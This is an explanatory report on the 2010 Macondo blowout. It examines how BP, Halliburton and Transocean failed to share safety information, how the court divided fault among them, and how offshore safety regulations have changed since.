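Part of the advisory was a general reminder not to be complacent, which may not have achieved much. The Chief Counsel's team thought that if BP had warned the crew about the cement, they would probably have dismissed the warning once they believed the test had passed. They could easily have dismissed a reminder to stay alert in the same way.

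But the 5 April advisory also contained practical instructions. Before replacing the mud, a crew had to identify:

- the volumes they would pump
- the pumping rates
- the position of each boundary between fluids at all times
- the resulting "U-tube" pressures
- the point at which the well would become underbalanced

A U-tube pressure is the difference in weight between two connected columns of fluid. Nobody in the drillers' cabin appears to have calculated it on 20 April. If the crew had known the expected figure, they would have had a reason to stop at the first reading of the test. They would also have known from the fifth item roughly when the seawater would make the well too light.

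The Chief Counsel's team slightly overstated its finding that there was no evidence the crew followed any of the five steps, since the mud engineer Leo Lindner had written down some of the volumes. The advisory also warned that monitoring the displaced volume alone was inadequate. Paul Johnson, Transocean's rig manager for the Deepwater Horizon, told lawyers he had not known this on 20 April. If he did not know, Transocean could not safely assume that the crew did.

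Delivering the advisory might not have been enough, because Transocean had limited the changes to completion work. A crew abandoning a well could reasonably have thought the changes did not apply to them. Someone in the Gulf had to recognise that the danger was the same and tell the crew to do the calculations.

The investigations themselves were also incomplete, which better distribution of their findings could not have fixed. Transocean had noted that the Sedco 711's mudlogger gave a warning and then fell silent, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that neither Shell's nor Transocean's corrective actions dealt with communication between mudloggers and drillers. Transocean also did not try to find out why the crew had explained away the data, and its remedy was mostly to remind crews of their responsibilities.

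### Macondo's own kick on 8 March

The Deepwater Horizon's crew knew about the kick of 8 March firsthand. They were drilling at about 13,250 feet when fluid began entering the well, and it flowed for roughly 30 minutes before they closed the blowout preventer. By then the well had gained 35 barrels. Transocean considered any gain over 20 barrels "less than ideal", and in 2009 its crews had caught 84% of their kicks before that point.

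The signs on 8 March were more flow out of the well, a slow rise in the tank levels, more gas and a fall in the circulating pressure. Dewey Revette, Stephen Curtis, Donald Clark and the mudlogger Joseph Keith were involved that day and were on duty again on the evening of 20 April. Oil & Gas Journal's *Report cites decisions, multiple causes for Macondo well blowout, oil spill* (2011) reported the joint federal inquiry's finding that ten of the 11 people responsible for well control on 8 March were also on duty that evening.

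The kick was expensive because the drill pipe stuck, and BP had to cut it and drill a new path around it. BP asked its in-house geology and engineering specialists to analyse what had happened, and on 18 March it sent a "lessons learned" document to its drilling and completions staff in the Gulf. The specialists advised staff to look at all the signs of a change in pore pressure together, discuss any change at once and accept some false alarms. They also wrote that people on the rig and in Houston needed to communicate better, having missed or failed to discuss subtle signs before each well control event.

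This was good advice, but it was about predicting the pressure in new rock, which mattered much less once drilling stopped. BP did not investigate why the crew had taken half an hour to notice the kick, according to Energy Voice's report on the inquiry's findings. BP's rules also required a report in its company-wide incident system, but nobody filed one. John Guide, the wells team leader, said he had not known about the requirement.

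Guide saw that the response had been slow. He told BP's well site leaders to "up their game" and spoke to Transocean and Sperry staff about watching the well more closely. But BP had addressed its written lessons to its own staff, and no company explained to the crew how they had missed the signs.

Transocean's manual required a root cause analysis after a kick. In its report on the 8 March kick, the company attributed it to drilling into abnormal pressure, gave few details and listed no corrective actions. Its rig manager emailed Guide on 18 March about improving the crew's ability to recognise hazards. But according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, neither BP nor Transocean connected the kick with earlier incidents on Transocean's rigs.

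One of these incidents was on the Sedco 711. Another happened on 20 February 2009 on the M.G. Hulme, Jr., a Transocean rig drilling for the Italian company Eni off West Africa. Fluid entered the well while the crew had the pumps off to investigate a problem, and they did not detect it until gas had passed the blowout preventer. Revette and Jason Anderson missed the flow at Macondo in much the same way. Transocean could have learned from the three earlier incidents that its crews were slow to recognise kicks in more than one kind of work, on three different customers' wells.

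On 14 April, the day Transocean issued its North Sea advisory, BP's drilling leaders were given a presentation with a similar message. It included the finding that warning signs of trouble in a well were usually present but "invisible in the mountain of data". The monitoring system BP was planning in response was meant for drilling.

There was some reason to concentrate on drilling, since a 2001 study cited by the Chief Counsel's team found that only one of 48 deepwater kicks in the Gulf was associated with abandoning a well. But a recent blowout had shown the danger later in a well's life. On 21 August 2009 the Montara well, in the Timor Sea off northern Australia, blew out after its crew had pumped the cement for the production casing, the same stage Macondo had reached. It released 400 to 1,500 barrels of oil and gas a day for ten weeks. Investigators found that people there had drawn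 an "unwarranted level of comfort" from the presence of a barrier.

Guide had wanted the extra attention after 8 March to last until the Deepwater Horizon left the well. After the blowout, he conceded that it had apparently lasted only until the negative pressure test.

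## Whose duty was it to share, and did the silos cause the blowout?

BP had the widest duty to share safety information at Macondo because it directed the work and had the final say on both the cement and the pressure test. Halliburton and Transocean also had duties to share, and both fell short. The silos between the companies made the blowout more likely, but the error most clearly linked to it was a decision that BP and Transocean staff made together while a gauge in front of them showed the warning.

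### What each company argued

BP's internal investigators listed eight failures involving several companies and argued that no single one caused the disaster. The cement, pressure test, monitoring and blowout preventer each gave someone a chance to prevent or limit it. This is accurate, but it leaves open who should have made sure that the people responsible for one safeguard knew about weaknesses in another.

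At the civil trial, BP blamed Halliburton more directly. Judge Carl Barbier heard the case from February to April 2013 and summarised the arguments in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014). BP argued that Halliburton's cement was defective from the start because it contained a defoamer, which suppresses bubbles. BP also said that Halliburton's Jesse Gagliano knew this, and that Halliburton had not shared test results that suggested the cement was unstable.

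Transocean argued that BP had withheld what the drill crew needed to judge the risk, and the record supports much of this. Lawyers for the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found that BP's engineers knew of many reasons to doubt the cement. They had used a small volume of it, pumped it slowly, and skipped a full "bottoms up", which means circulating the mud from the bottom of the well to the surface, partly to clear out debris. They had also had trouble with valves near the bottom of the casing. BP's engineers did not stress these risks to Transocean's crew or to the mudloggers.

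Transocean's argument is weaker about the crew's own job. The Chief Counsel's team pointed out that a crew watching a well should always assume that a barrier might fail. Transocean also told the court that it had only operated the machinery while BP controlled the work. Barbier rejected this, partly because the drillers could close the blowout preventer without BP's approval.

Halliburton argued that the operator makes the decisions and bears the risk. At trial it defended the stability of its cement only half-heartedly, in Barbier's view. It mainly argued that unstable cement had not caused the blowout, and blamed either a breach in the casing or BP's choices about how to place the cement. It also pointed out that cement jobs often fail and that crews can repair them, and argued that BP could therefore still have prevented the blowout by reading the pressure test correctly.

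Other contractors saw their role similarly. The Chief Counsel's team quoted a Weatherford technician who described the prevailing view as "Third party, we do what the company man requests." The company man is the well site leader. The team replied to Halliburton that an operator can direct a job responsibly only if the contractor gives it all the relevant information. Halliburton had also chosen which foam test results to send BP, which does not fit its claim that it simply followed instructions.

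### What the contracts required

Halliburton's contract supported part of its defence. BP agreed to receive Halliburton's recommendations "as opinions only", without any warranty. Under BP's internal guidance, it was also "unacceptable" for its drilling engineers to rely on a service company's expertise. BP therefore had to check the cement design itself, which weakened its later claim that it had relied on Halliburton as a leading cementing company.

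But the contract also made Halliburton responsible for recommending a slurry and testing it. The court held that Halliburton failed in its testing duty because it was slow to run the tests and did not disclose all the results. The "opinions only" clause meant that BP took the risk of following Halliburton's advice, but it did not justify withholding the test results behind that advice.

Transocean had primary responsibility for monitoring the well. Its crew could stop the work if they doubted the pressure test, and BP could not force them to continue. Halliburton's contract made its mudloggers a "second pair of eyes" and required them to report anomalies to the drill crew. These duties overlapped so that one group could catch what another missed.

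The contracts divided the financial risk differently. They included indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's liabilities, and releases, which are promises not to claim against it. Barbier had indicated earlier that gross negligence by Transocean or Halliburton would cancel its release, though not its indemnity. He found both companies negligent but not grossly negligent, so their indemnities and releases remained enforceable against BP. For example, Transocean was liable to government bodies for the cost of removing oil, but its indemnity passed that cost to BP.

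Indemnities could weaken a contractor's financial reason to press a warning, since the operator would pay for much of the damage. It's hard to show that they had this effect at Macondo. Gagliano said he kept silent about the cement bond log because such advice was not Halliburton's role, and he did not mention indemnities. Transocean also had strong reasons to avoid a blowout, because its own employees and rig were in danger.

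BP and Transocean also had a "bridging document", which was supposed to join their two safety systems. The Chemical Safety Board found that it covered only six personal safety matters, such as the height at which workers needed fall protection. It did not cover loss of well control, so it did not specify who would write the steps for a negative pressure test, who would calculate the expected pressures or when someone had to call Houston.

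Barbier was less critical. He found that BP did have a system for managing major accident hazards, though it applied to the rig only by "bridging" to Transocean's system, and that the evidence had not shown BP's system to be defective or a cause of the blowout. He and the Board could reasonably disagree, because the Board was looking for weaknesses that future operators could fix, while Barbier was deciding what the parties had proved in court. The missing procedures still left gaps on 20 April, because each company expected the other to supply the details of the test.

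### How the court divided the fault

Barbier assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. He found BP reckless and the other two negligent. He also found BP's exploration company guilty of gross negligence and wilful misconduct under the Clean Water Act. This raised the maximum civil penalty from $1,100 to at least $4,000 per barrel of oil spilled.

The percentages do not measure how badly each company shared information. Barbier called Halliburton's conduct over the cement "egregious", but he assigned no legal fault for it because he did not think unstable cement had caused the blowout. Halliburton's 3% was for its mudlogger's failure to notice the rising pressure during the sheen test, between 9.08 and 9.14 p.m.

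Most of Transocean's 30% share of the fault did not concern information sharing either. Its crew helped misread the pressure test, failed to close the well when they stopped the pumps at about 9.30, and sent the escaping gas to equipment that could not handle it instead of sending it overboard. Transocean had also maintained the blowout preventer badly, and the rig's captain was too slow to disconnect the rig from the well. Barbier gave BP a larger share partly because BP had created the dangerous situation over a longer period, while Transocean's crew had only minutes to respond.

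Barbier listed eight negligent acts by BP that caused the blowout. Only one was plainly a failure to give another company information. BP did not give the drill crew a schedule of the pressures to expect while they replaced the mud. The other acts included drilling the last 100 feet with too little margin, not running the cement bond log and misreading the pressure test.

Barbier judged BP's decision not to run the log more harshly than the Chief Counsel's team, who acknowledged that most operators would have waited to run one. He held that a prudent operator who knew what BP knew would have run it. Mark Hafle, BP's senior drilling engineer, told the company's investigators he had expected a poor cement job because BP used only six centralizers. In Barbier's view, the log would have shown that the cement was in the wrong place, and BP could have tried to repair it.

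#### The telephone call at 8.52 p.m.

The finding of recklessness depended heavily on a call between Hafle in Houston and Donald Vidrine, the BP well site leader on duty. Earlier accounts disagreed about whether Vidrine had mentioned the pressure on the drill pipe, but the court accepted notes of Hafle's interview with BP's investigators. According to the notes, Vidrine told Hafle that the drill pipe still had pressure while the kill line had none. Hafle answered that this could not happen in a properly set up test, and suggested trapped pressure or a closed valve as the cause.

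The call ended at 9.02, about 36 minutes before oil and gas rose past the blowout preventer. To repeat the test, the crew would first have stopped the pumps and closed the annular preventer. Barbier found that these two steps alone would have secured the well. But Vidrine apparently did not tell Transocean's crew about Hafle's objection, and at 9.14 he ordered them to resume pumping. Hafle did not look at the test data on his computer or call back.

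This evidence is limited because neither man testified at the trial and the notes were not a verbatim record. Hafle also told the investigators that he had not been sure which of the two tests Vidrine was describing, and that Vidrine had said he was fully satisfied with the result. Barbier answered that Hafle could have asked which test Vidrine meant. That seems right, since asking would have taken little effort and much depended on the answer.

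BP left the call out of its published investigation report and wrote that it had found no evidence that anyone on the rig had consulted outsiders about the abnormal pressure. Barbier called this "patently false" because BP's investigators had known about the call. They said they had left it out because it came after the group had accepted the test, but Barbier inferred that they had wanted to avoid more blame for BP.

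Barbier also doubted the BP witnesses who attributed the "bladder effect" theory to Transocean's Jason Anderson. He thought it had more likely come from BP's Bob Kaluza, who explained it in detail in an email five days after the blowout and did not credit Anderson. The inference is reasonable but not strong, because Kaluza could have adopted Anderson's idea and elaborated on it. Who proposed the theory also makes little difference to BP's responsibility, since BP's well site leaders accepted it and had the final say.

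#### Why the court thought the unstable cement was not a cause

Barbier's conclusion about the cement depends on what happened before Halliburton pumped it. The casing had a float collar near the bottom, a device with valves that stayed open while the crew lowered the pipe. The crew then had to convert them into one-way valves so that cement could not flow back up. BP struggled to do this, and afterwards the pressure needed to circulate mud was unexpectedly low.

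Barbier found that the float collar never converted and that the attempt to convert it had breached the shoe track. The cement flowed out through this breach to the wrong place, and oil and gas later entered the casing through it. On this view, even perfectly stable cement would have failed, because it would not have covered all the layers that held oil and gas.

He also found that, if there was no breach, the defoamer and the extra retarder made the foam unstable, and BP and Halliburton shared the blame. Even then, he was not convinced that the plain cement meant for the shoe track would have failed.

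BP disputed the breach theory, and the Chief Counsel's team had put more weight on unstable foam. Nobody can inspect that part of the well, so the cement's failure is much better established than its cause. The cause matters to the silo argument because Halliburton's unreported test results can directly explain the blowout only if the quality of the foam made a difference.

### Secrecy and destroyed evidence after the blowout

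Halliburton's secrecy made the investigation harder. The company withheld its additives from BP's investigators and its full test method from Chevron. It also refused to give the Chief Counsel's team documents about its internal policies and procedures.

There is little sign that trade secrecy hid the main danger in the cement from BP before the blowout. Halliburton had told BP in several messages that the blend contained the defoamer. On 7 December 2009 Gagliano emailed Hafle and BP's Brian Morel that they could not use leftover cement on the Marianas, the first rig at Macondo, for foam because of the defoamer. About two months later Gagliano had Halliburton's laboratory test a foamed recipe made from another leftover blend with the same additive.

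Halliburton's procedures advised against this combination. Gagliano added a surfactant, which can counteract a defoamer if there is enough surfactant, so the design was not certain to fail. But an expert witness for the government testified that the defoamer made testing especially important. Barbier inferred that BP understood the danger too. BP also had a financial reason to use the leftover cement, which it had already paid for and would otherwise have had to pay to dispose of.

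The US Department of Justice's *Halliburton Agrees to Plead Guilty to Destruction of Evidence* announced a single charge, for conduct after the blowout. In about May 2010 the company had a manager run two computer simulations, which showed little difference between using six centralizers and 21, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf oil spill*. Someone then directed the manager to destroy the results, and he did. Similar destruction followed in June, and investigators could not recover the original files.

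Halliburton was blaming the cement's failure on BP's decision to use only six centralizers. The destroyed results are a good reason to distrust its claim that the missing centralizers were decisive, but they do not prove that the number made no difference, because nobody outside the company can now check the simulations.

DW's *Halliburton 'guilty' in BP spill* (2013) reported that Halliburton had agreed to pay a $200,000 fine, the legal maximum, and serve three years' probation. The company separately donated $55 million to the National Fish and Wildlife Foundation. The US Department of Justice's *Halliburton Pleads Guilty to Destruction of Evidence* later confirmed the guilty plea and sentence, and announced a charge against a former Halliburton manager.

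None of this could have caused the blowout, and the company's guilty plea does not show that it deliberately hid the foam results in April. But its later conduct does make its unsupported accounts of that month less credible, and BP's omission of the telephone call should make BP's accounts less credible too.

### Which information was missing, and which did people ignore?

A silo can cause an accident only if the missing information could have changed a decision. The table applies four questions to the main warnings.

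| Information | Existed in time? | Reached those deciding? | Understood? | Acted on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed February foam test | Yes | Yes, BP had it | No sign of it | No |
| Failed 13 April foam test | Yes | Not BP | Unclear inside Halliburton | Halliburton repeated the test |
| Defoamer in the cement | Yes | Yes, BP and Halliburton | Probably | Halliburton added surfactant |
| Prediction of channels in the cement | Yes | Yes, two BP managers | Partly | No |
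| BP's doubts about the cement job | Yes | Vidrine in part, but not Transocean's crew | Unclear | No |
| Expected pressures for the test | No | – | – | – |
| 1,400 psi on the drill pipe | Yes | Yes, both companies | No | Explained away |
| Hafle's objection by telephone | Yes | Vidrine, but apparently not Transocean's crew | Unclear | No |
| Sedco 711 lesson | Yes | No sign that it reached the rig | – | – |
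| Slow response to the 8 March kick | Yes | Yes, both companies | Partly | Only for a while |

In half of these cases, the decision-makers had the information. That count doesn't show how much each case mattered, and some of the missing information was important.

The unreported April foam test is the clearest example of a silo between two companies. BP had asked for test results, but Halliburton did not report that the foam had failed. If Gagliano had phoned Morel on 15 April to say that the foam had failed again, BP would have found this much harder to overlook than a density figure in an attachment, and might have delayed the job or changed the recipe.

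But BP's conduct makes that uncertain. It had the failed February test result for six weeks, knew that extra retarder could destabilise the foam, and went ahead without the final result. If Barbier was right about the breach, a better cement mix would have escaped through it too. The warning could then have helped only indirectly, by persuading BP to run the log or treat the pressure test with more suspicion.

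The Sedco 711 lesson could have helped the crew regardless of what had gone wrong with the cement, because Transocean's advisory told crews to calculate the expected pressures. But the advisory was written for completion work, so at most it would have improved the crew's chances.

BP had doubts about the cement, but the Chief Counsel's team thought its engineers had failed to stress the risks to BP's own well site leaders. Barbier found that one of those leaders, Vidrine, knew about many of the decisions that had made the job risky, including the use of fewer centralizers and the trouble with the float collar. Both findings can be true, since Vidrine may have known the facts without anyone explaining what they meant for the test. There is no similar evidence that Transocean's drillers knew about all these risks.

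Hafle's objection was probably the most valuable information that did not reach the drillers. It came from a senior engineer, it concerned the exact reading that had puzzled them, and they had the authority to close the well themselves. The most important reason Barbier gave for treating Transocean's part in the misread test more leniently was that the drillers had not heard the objection. But it did reach the man with the final say, and he continued anyway.

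The 1,400 psi reading is the strongest evidence against silos as the main cause, because BP's leaders and Transocean's drillers both saw it and discussed it together. The experts at trial agreed that people in the industry easily understand what counts as a pass, and Transocean's own expert said that an inconclusive result counts as a failure.

BP and Transocean later admitted much of this in separate guilty pleas. BP admitted in November 2012 that its well site leaders had supervised the test negligently and failed to alert engineers onshore. Transocean admitted in January 2013 that it and BP had not investigated the abnormal drill pipe pressure further. Companies negotiate these statements, but both had good reason to admit no more than they had to.

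If the group had declared the test a failure, the crew could have kept the heavy mud in the well while BP repaired the cement. Barbier concluded that this would have prevented the blowout, even if every company had kept all its other secrets. Sharing the April foam test or the Sedco 711 lesson would only have made it more likely that someone stopped the job.

The silos did make the mistake easier to make. The people at the test had no written criteria for passing it or expected pressures, and they had heard that the cement job went well. BP also had no clear rule requiring them to call Houston. Pat O'Bryan, BP's head of drilling in the Gulf, and David Sims, another senior manager, were visiting the rig during the test. Both were engineers, and there is no sign that the well site leaders asked either of them about the reading.

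Sims and three other BP employees later told the Chief Counsel's team that they would have insisted on more testing. O'Bryan answered Kaluza's emailed explanation of the bladder effect with more than 300 question marks. The team believed that a consultation would probably have changed the outcome. Hafle, an engineer, did hear about the conflicting pressures and did not stop the job, which is a reason for caution. However, he heard after the group had accepted the test, and an engineer consulted earlier might have been more willing to object.

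### Bias, cost, organisation and regulation

The Chemical Safety Board attributed the misread test to confirmation bias. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins made a related argument in *Disastrous Decisions* (2012), that the safeguards at Macondo were not independent because people relaxed at each step when they believed an earlier one had worked. BP skipped the log because the well had returned all its fluid. The drillers later seem to have trusted the cement because they thought it had passed the pressure test.

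Bias explains why several people could look at the same gauge and reach the wrong answer. The silos reinforced that bias, because BP's reassuring reports about the cement gave the group a belief to defend. But bias does not explain why nobody had calculated the expected pressures before the test.

Cost pressure helps explain that lack of preparation. The Deepwater Horizon Study Group, an independent expert group based at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2011 that BP had repeatedly chosen guaranteed savings over protection against a disaster that might not happen. Consistent with this, the commission found that the project's risk register, its list of possible problems and their consequences, covered effects on time and cost but not safety.

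The Chief Counsel's team found that BP's engineers had made individual decisions to save time without considering the combined effect on safety, but it did not conclude that they had knowingly traded lives for money. Barbier went further about some of these decisions, holding that the desire to save money or time had driven BP to drill the last 100 feet, skip the log and use leftover material as spacer. Cost is a less convincing explanation for accepting the 1,400 psi, because the group had already spent three hours on the test and repeating it would have cost very little compared with the danger.

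Hopkins also blamed BP's decentralised engineering. He argued that engineers who report to managers responsible for cost and schedule have too little independence to resist those managers, and that a company should give its technical specialists a separate line of authority. BP did not show its own cementing expert the laboratory data, which is consistent with his argument.

BP had moved towards separate reporting lines at the start of April. Until then, the engineering and operations leaders at Macondo had reported to the same manager. Afterwards, the only manager over both was O'Bryan, who was responsible for drilling across the Gulf. John Guide, the wells team leader, wrote to Sims on 17 April that last-minute changes had left his well site leaders "flying by the seat of [their] pants", and asked, "What is my authority?" Sims replied that nothing had really changed and that some late changes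 were unavoidable.

The confusion suggests that a new reporting line can create new silos unless everyone knows who decides. Hafle told BP's investigators he had no idea who was responsible for making sure the team followed the company's drilling safety standards. Hopkins could still be right about independent engineers, since BP had made the change only weeks earlier and in the middle of a difficult well.

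BP required outside specialists to review a well before drilling began, but required no similar review once the work was under way. It required a formal assessment of changes to the approved well plan, but not of drilling procedures such as temporary abandonment. Almost every decision that the Chief Counsel's team linked to the blowout came after drilling began. BP also admitted that its standards had required a formal risk assessment of the cement outside the casing, which might have led BP's team to run the log. Nobody on BP's team seems to have raised the requirement.

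Weak regulation let these gaps remain. The National Academies committee concluded that the regulators had not shown enough awareness of the well's risks and narrow safety margins. The Minerals Management Service approved BP's abandonment plan in under 80 minutes on 16 April. The next day Morel emailed his colleagues to ask whether the rules required a negative pressure test, because he could not find anything specific.

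A regulator checking the plan in an office could not have seen the 1,400 psi reading. But it could have required BP to submit a written procedure with the expected pressures and a clear pass mark, which would have made it much easier for both companies' people to recognise the failure. Barbier found that BP and Transocean both broke an existing rule to keep the well under control at all times, but that rule did not cover how to run or judge the test.

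## What must operators and contractors now tell each other?

In US waters, an operator must now agree in writing on safety practices with each contractor, tell contractors about known hazards, and follow federal rules for negative pressure tests. These duties address several of the gaps at Macondo. They would have done less about Halliburton's unreported foam tests, because the safety management rules mostly require operators to inform contractors and require contractors to report little to operators.

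### What the operator must settle with its contractors

Every offshore operator must run a safety and environmental management system (SEMS), a written programme for finding and controlling hazards. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced this requirement's origins in *Lessons Learned* (2011), the reform part of its final report. The former Minerals Management Service had wanted to require such programmes since the early 2000s, but the American Petroleum Institute (API) resisted, arguing for voluntary practices. The Interior Department announced a mandatory version in September 2010, five months after the blowout.

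The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) now regulates offshore safety and enforces the rules in *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*. The requirements described here are from the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, as of 14 August 2026. Before a contractor starts work, the operator must evaluate its safety record and document an agreement with it on safety and environmental practices. Contractors include cementers, mudloggers and the company that owns the rig. The operator must also verify that contractors follow its SEMS programme and periodically evaluate how their workers perform.

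Other SEMS duties correspond to particular failures at Macondo:

| Failure at Macondo | What the operator must do now |
|---|---|
| Transocean's crew did not know how many doubts BP had about the cement | Inform contractors of known hazards at the facility |
| BP kept changing the abandonment plan and used an untried spacer | Review changes to procedures, materials and personnel in advance, then inform and train the contractors they affect |
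| BP and Transocean each expected the other to supply the details of the pressure test | Write operating procedures and make them accessible to everyone involved |
| The mudlogger did not know which tanks the crew was using | Analyse each job step by step with everyone taking part, who must all sign the analysis |
| Transocean's North Sea lesson did not reach the rig | Consider earlier related incidents when analysing hazards |

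The duty to disclose hazards is vague about the well. The rule's examples are fires, explosions, slips, trips, falls, other injuries and lifting. BP's doubts about the cement would arguably count, since failed cement can lead to an explosion. But an operator could cover most of that list without mentioning the well. The "bridging document" between BP and Transocean had the same weakness.

The rule on changes is stricter and requires the operator to record the technical basis for a change and its effect on safety before making it. BP's system had exempted drilling procedures such as temporary abandonment from this kind of review.

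Contractors have to tell the operator much less. They must have written safe work practices and make their safety policies and proof of their workers' expertise available. All personnel must have a way to report unsafe conditions. But the SEMS rules do not expressly require a cementing company to send the operator the results of a failed laboratory test. An operator can add that duty to the contract, but BP's contract already made Halliburton responsible for testing, and BP had asked for the data.

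The Montara blowout of 2009 shows how little information a contractor may have to volunteer. Halliburton had cemented that well too, and the cement failed. *Lessons Learned* reports that the Australian inquiry thought it inappropriate to criticise Halliburton because the operator controlled the cementing. The inquiry found that nobody had required or expected the company to "value add" by doing more than follow instructions. Putting one company in charge of the whole well is sensible because somebody has to combine the information, but it gives a contractor with bad news an excuse to wait until the operator asks.

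The rules on learning from incidents also do not require operators to share findings with other companies. An operator must circulate the findings of an investigation to similar facilities and appropriate people "within their organization". If a near miss like the one on the Sedco 711 happened on a Shell well in the Gulf today, this rule would make Shell inform its own similar facilities, but Shell would not have to tell BP, even if BP had hired a rig from the same contractor.

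### Who can stop the job, and who can restart it

In 2013, BSEE added rules on "stop work authority" and "ultimate work authority". The first lets everyone on the facility halt a job or decline a task that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. The job can restart only when the person with ultimate work authority decides the danger has passed, and someone must put that decision in writing. The operator must name this person and make sure everybody knows who it is, including when the role changes hands. If a rig and another facility work together, one person must have authority over the whole operation.

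Transocean's crew already had the right to stop work at Macondo, but some may not have felt free to use it. In March 2010 researchers surveyed Transocean employees onshore and on four rigs, including the Deepwater Horizon. According to *Lessons Learned*, 46% of the crew members surveyed thought that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

Stronger protection may help a worker who sees a danger but is afraid to speak. It would probably not have changed the decision on 20 April, because the people discussing the 1,400 psi pressure reading had persuaded themselves that it was harmless.

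### A pressure test with a pass mark

The regulator first required negative pressure tests in October 2010, after the blowout (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). Operators had to submit the test procedure and the criteria for success with their application to drill, and wait for approval. They then had to run the test on all wells, document the results, and provide them if the regulator asked.

Written criteria for a sealed well are the remedy that most closely matches a failure at Macondo. To write them, somebody has to work out beforehand what a sealed well should show, which apparently nobody did on 20 April. A driller who sees pressure on the drill pipe can then compare it with an agreed figure instead of debating what it might mean.

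The regulator later limited the requirement mainly to wells with a blowout preventer on the seabed, as at Macondo. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *When and how must I secure a well?* (2019), the crew must run a negative pressure test before removing such a preventer. If pressure builds up or the well flows during the test, federal rules require the operator to investigate immediately. If the operator confirms a failure, it must correct the problem, notify BSEE and get approval for the retest.

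One remaining weakness is that the operator's own people still decide whether the test failed. The group on the Deepwater Horizon did, in a sense, look for the cause of the pressure, and settled on the "bladder effect". Had they reasoned the same way under today's rule, they might again have seen nothing to report.

The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council committee had recommended a further safeguard, an independent review of every barrier test by a competent authority in near real time. Approving a pass mark weeks in advance is useful, but it does not ensure that a second person checks the readings.

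### Cement rules that do not depend on candour

The commission also found that there were no meaningful federal requirements for cementing a well or testing the cement. The regulator's 2012 final rule, reposted by vLex, adopted an API standard that lists the tests cement must pass before it counts as a barrier.

The same rule requires a mechanical barrier in the final casing in addition to the cement, so that the well stays closed if the cement fails. An interim version required two. Under the final rule, float valves like the ones BP struggled to convert at Macondo do not count as mechanical barriers.

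A second barrier protects the crew even if a cementing company keeps a bad result to itself or an operator overlooks one, so it may be a more dependable remedy than another duty to share information. Sharing is still necessary, because a crew that knows the cement is doubtful will watch the other barrier more carefully.

The operator and contractor must each share information with the other for a cement simulation to be useful, as the errors in Halliburton's model showed. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council committee recommended that the operator give contractors its most accurate well data for their simulations, and that all parties consider the results before acting on them.

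### Interface documents and the British safety case

API has tried to fill the gap that BP and Transocean's bridging document left. Its Bulletin 97, published in 2013, gives guidance on a "well construction interface document", which the operator and drilling contractor use to align the operator's SEMS with the contractor's safety practices for work on the well. At Macondo, a good interface document could have settled who had to prepare the pressure test.

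But the SEMS rules do not mention Bulletin 97. They require a documented agreement but leave most of its content to the companies. The bulletin also addresses the relationship between the operator and the drilling contractor, so news of a failed cement test would still have to reach the operator another way.

Britain requires a "safety case" for every offshore installation, fixed or mobile. It introduced the rule after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. In the safety case, the company responsible for the installation, which for a mobile rig is its owner, must identify the risks and show that it has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. It must also show that its management system can handle its arrangements with contractors. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reviews the case, and the company must keep it up to date.

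*Lessons Learned* treats SEMS as the American version of this approach, but the two systems give the main responsibility to different companies. In the Gulf, a rig works under the SEMS programme of whichever operator has hired it, while in Britain the rig's owner has to account for its safety whoever the customer is. The British arrangement should make it harder for a drilling contractor to treat the safety system as the operator's business.

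The British system still did not prevent the Sedco 711 incident, where the well plan had no chart of the pressures to expect. An opinion article in Offshore Engineer cited the incident as a reason not to regard the safety case as a "panacea", and questioned whether HSE was satisfied that the rig's case had been valid. The incident shows that a company can have a system for managing contractors while its crew lacks information about the pressures to expect on a particular day, though one near miss cannot show that safety cases do no good.

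### "Safety is not proprietary"

Rex Tillerson, then chief executive of ExxonMobil, told the National Commission in November 2010 that "safety is not proprietary". He meant that his company shared its best practices inside and outside the oil industry. The commission put the phrase at the head of its chapter on how companies should change.

The commission argued for more than best practices. Because no oil company performs every task on an offshore well, it thought a safety culture had to include all the contractors, whatever their contracts provided. It found that people on the rig had often made critical choices without realizing how much depended on those choices, alone or in combination. On this view, companies need to share the reasons for a decision and the risks it creates, as well as the instruction itself.

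General practices are easy to share because they embarrass nobody. Reporting a failed test on a customer's well is harder because it might lose the contractor money or damage its reputation. But Halliburton could have reported the density of a foam sample without revealing how it made its additives. Trade secrecy is therefore a poor reason to withhold a failed result, though it may justify protecting a formula.

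### How the rules stand in late 2026

Successive administrations have rewritten the rules on well design and blowout preventers. BSEE combined many of the post-Macondo requirements into a single well control rule in 2016 and revised parts of it in 2019, including those on cementing and real-time monitoring. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* records that environmental groups sued.

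In 2023 BSEE acknowledged that the 2019 version had "weakened certain safety provisions," and it tightened some of them again. Insurance Journal (2023) described the result as a revision rather than a complete reversal. For example, BSEE kept the interval between blowout preventer inspections at 21 days instead of returning to 14.

In February 2026, BSEE proposed another revision (Federal Register, 2026). Operators would get 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a blowout preventer failure. They would no longer send failure reports to BSEE if it had designated a third party to collect them. They would keep independent inspectors' qualifications on file and submit them only on request. BSEE estimated the total savings at about $434,000 over ten years, which is less than the Deepwater Horizon rig cost per day.

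Comments closed on 25 March, and no final version seems to have appeared by early October. The proposal would reduce what BSEE receives automatically, but it would not change the duties operators and contractors have to each other or the requirements for negative pressure tests.

The SEMS rules may change further. BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) included a plan to update the audit requirements and adopt a newer edition of the API practice behind the rules, with more ways to manage risk. BSEE does not seem to have published that proposal yet. The agenda also included a plan to make all future offshore rules expire five years after they take effect, unless the Interior Department extends them. Some existing rules would expire sooner. The current SEMS and well control rules are not among them, but a new SEMS rule could be temporary.

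### Can an audit show that people understand each other?

An independent auditor must lead a review of each operator's SEMS every three years, though the operator's own staff can make up the rest of the team. The operator sends BSEE the audit report and a plan for correcting any deficiencies. BSEE can also visit a facility to check whether people follow the programme.

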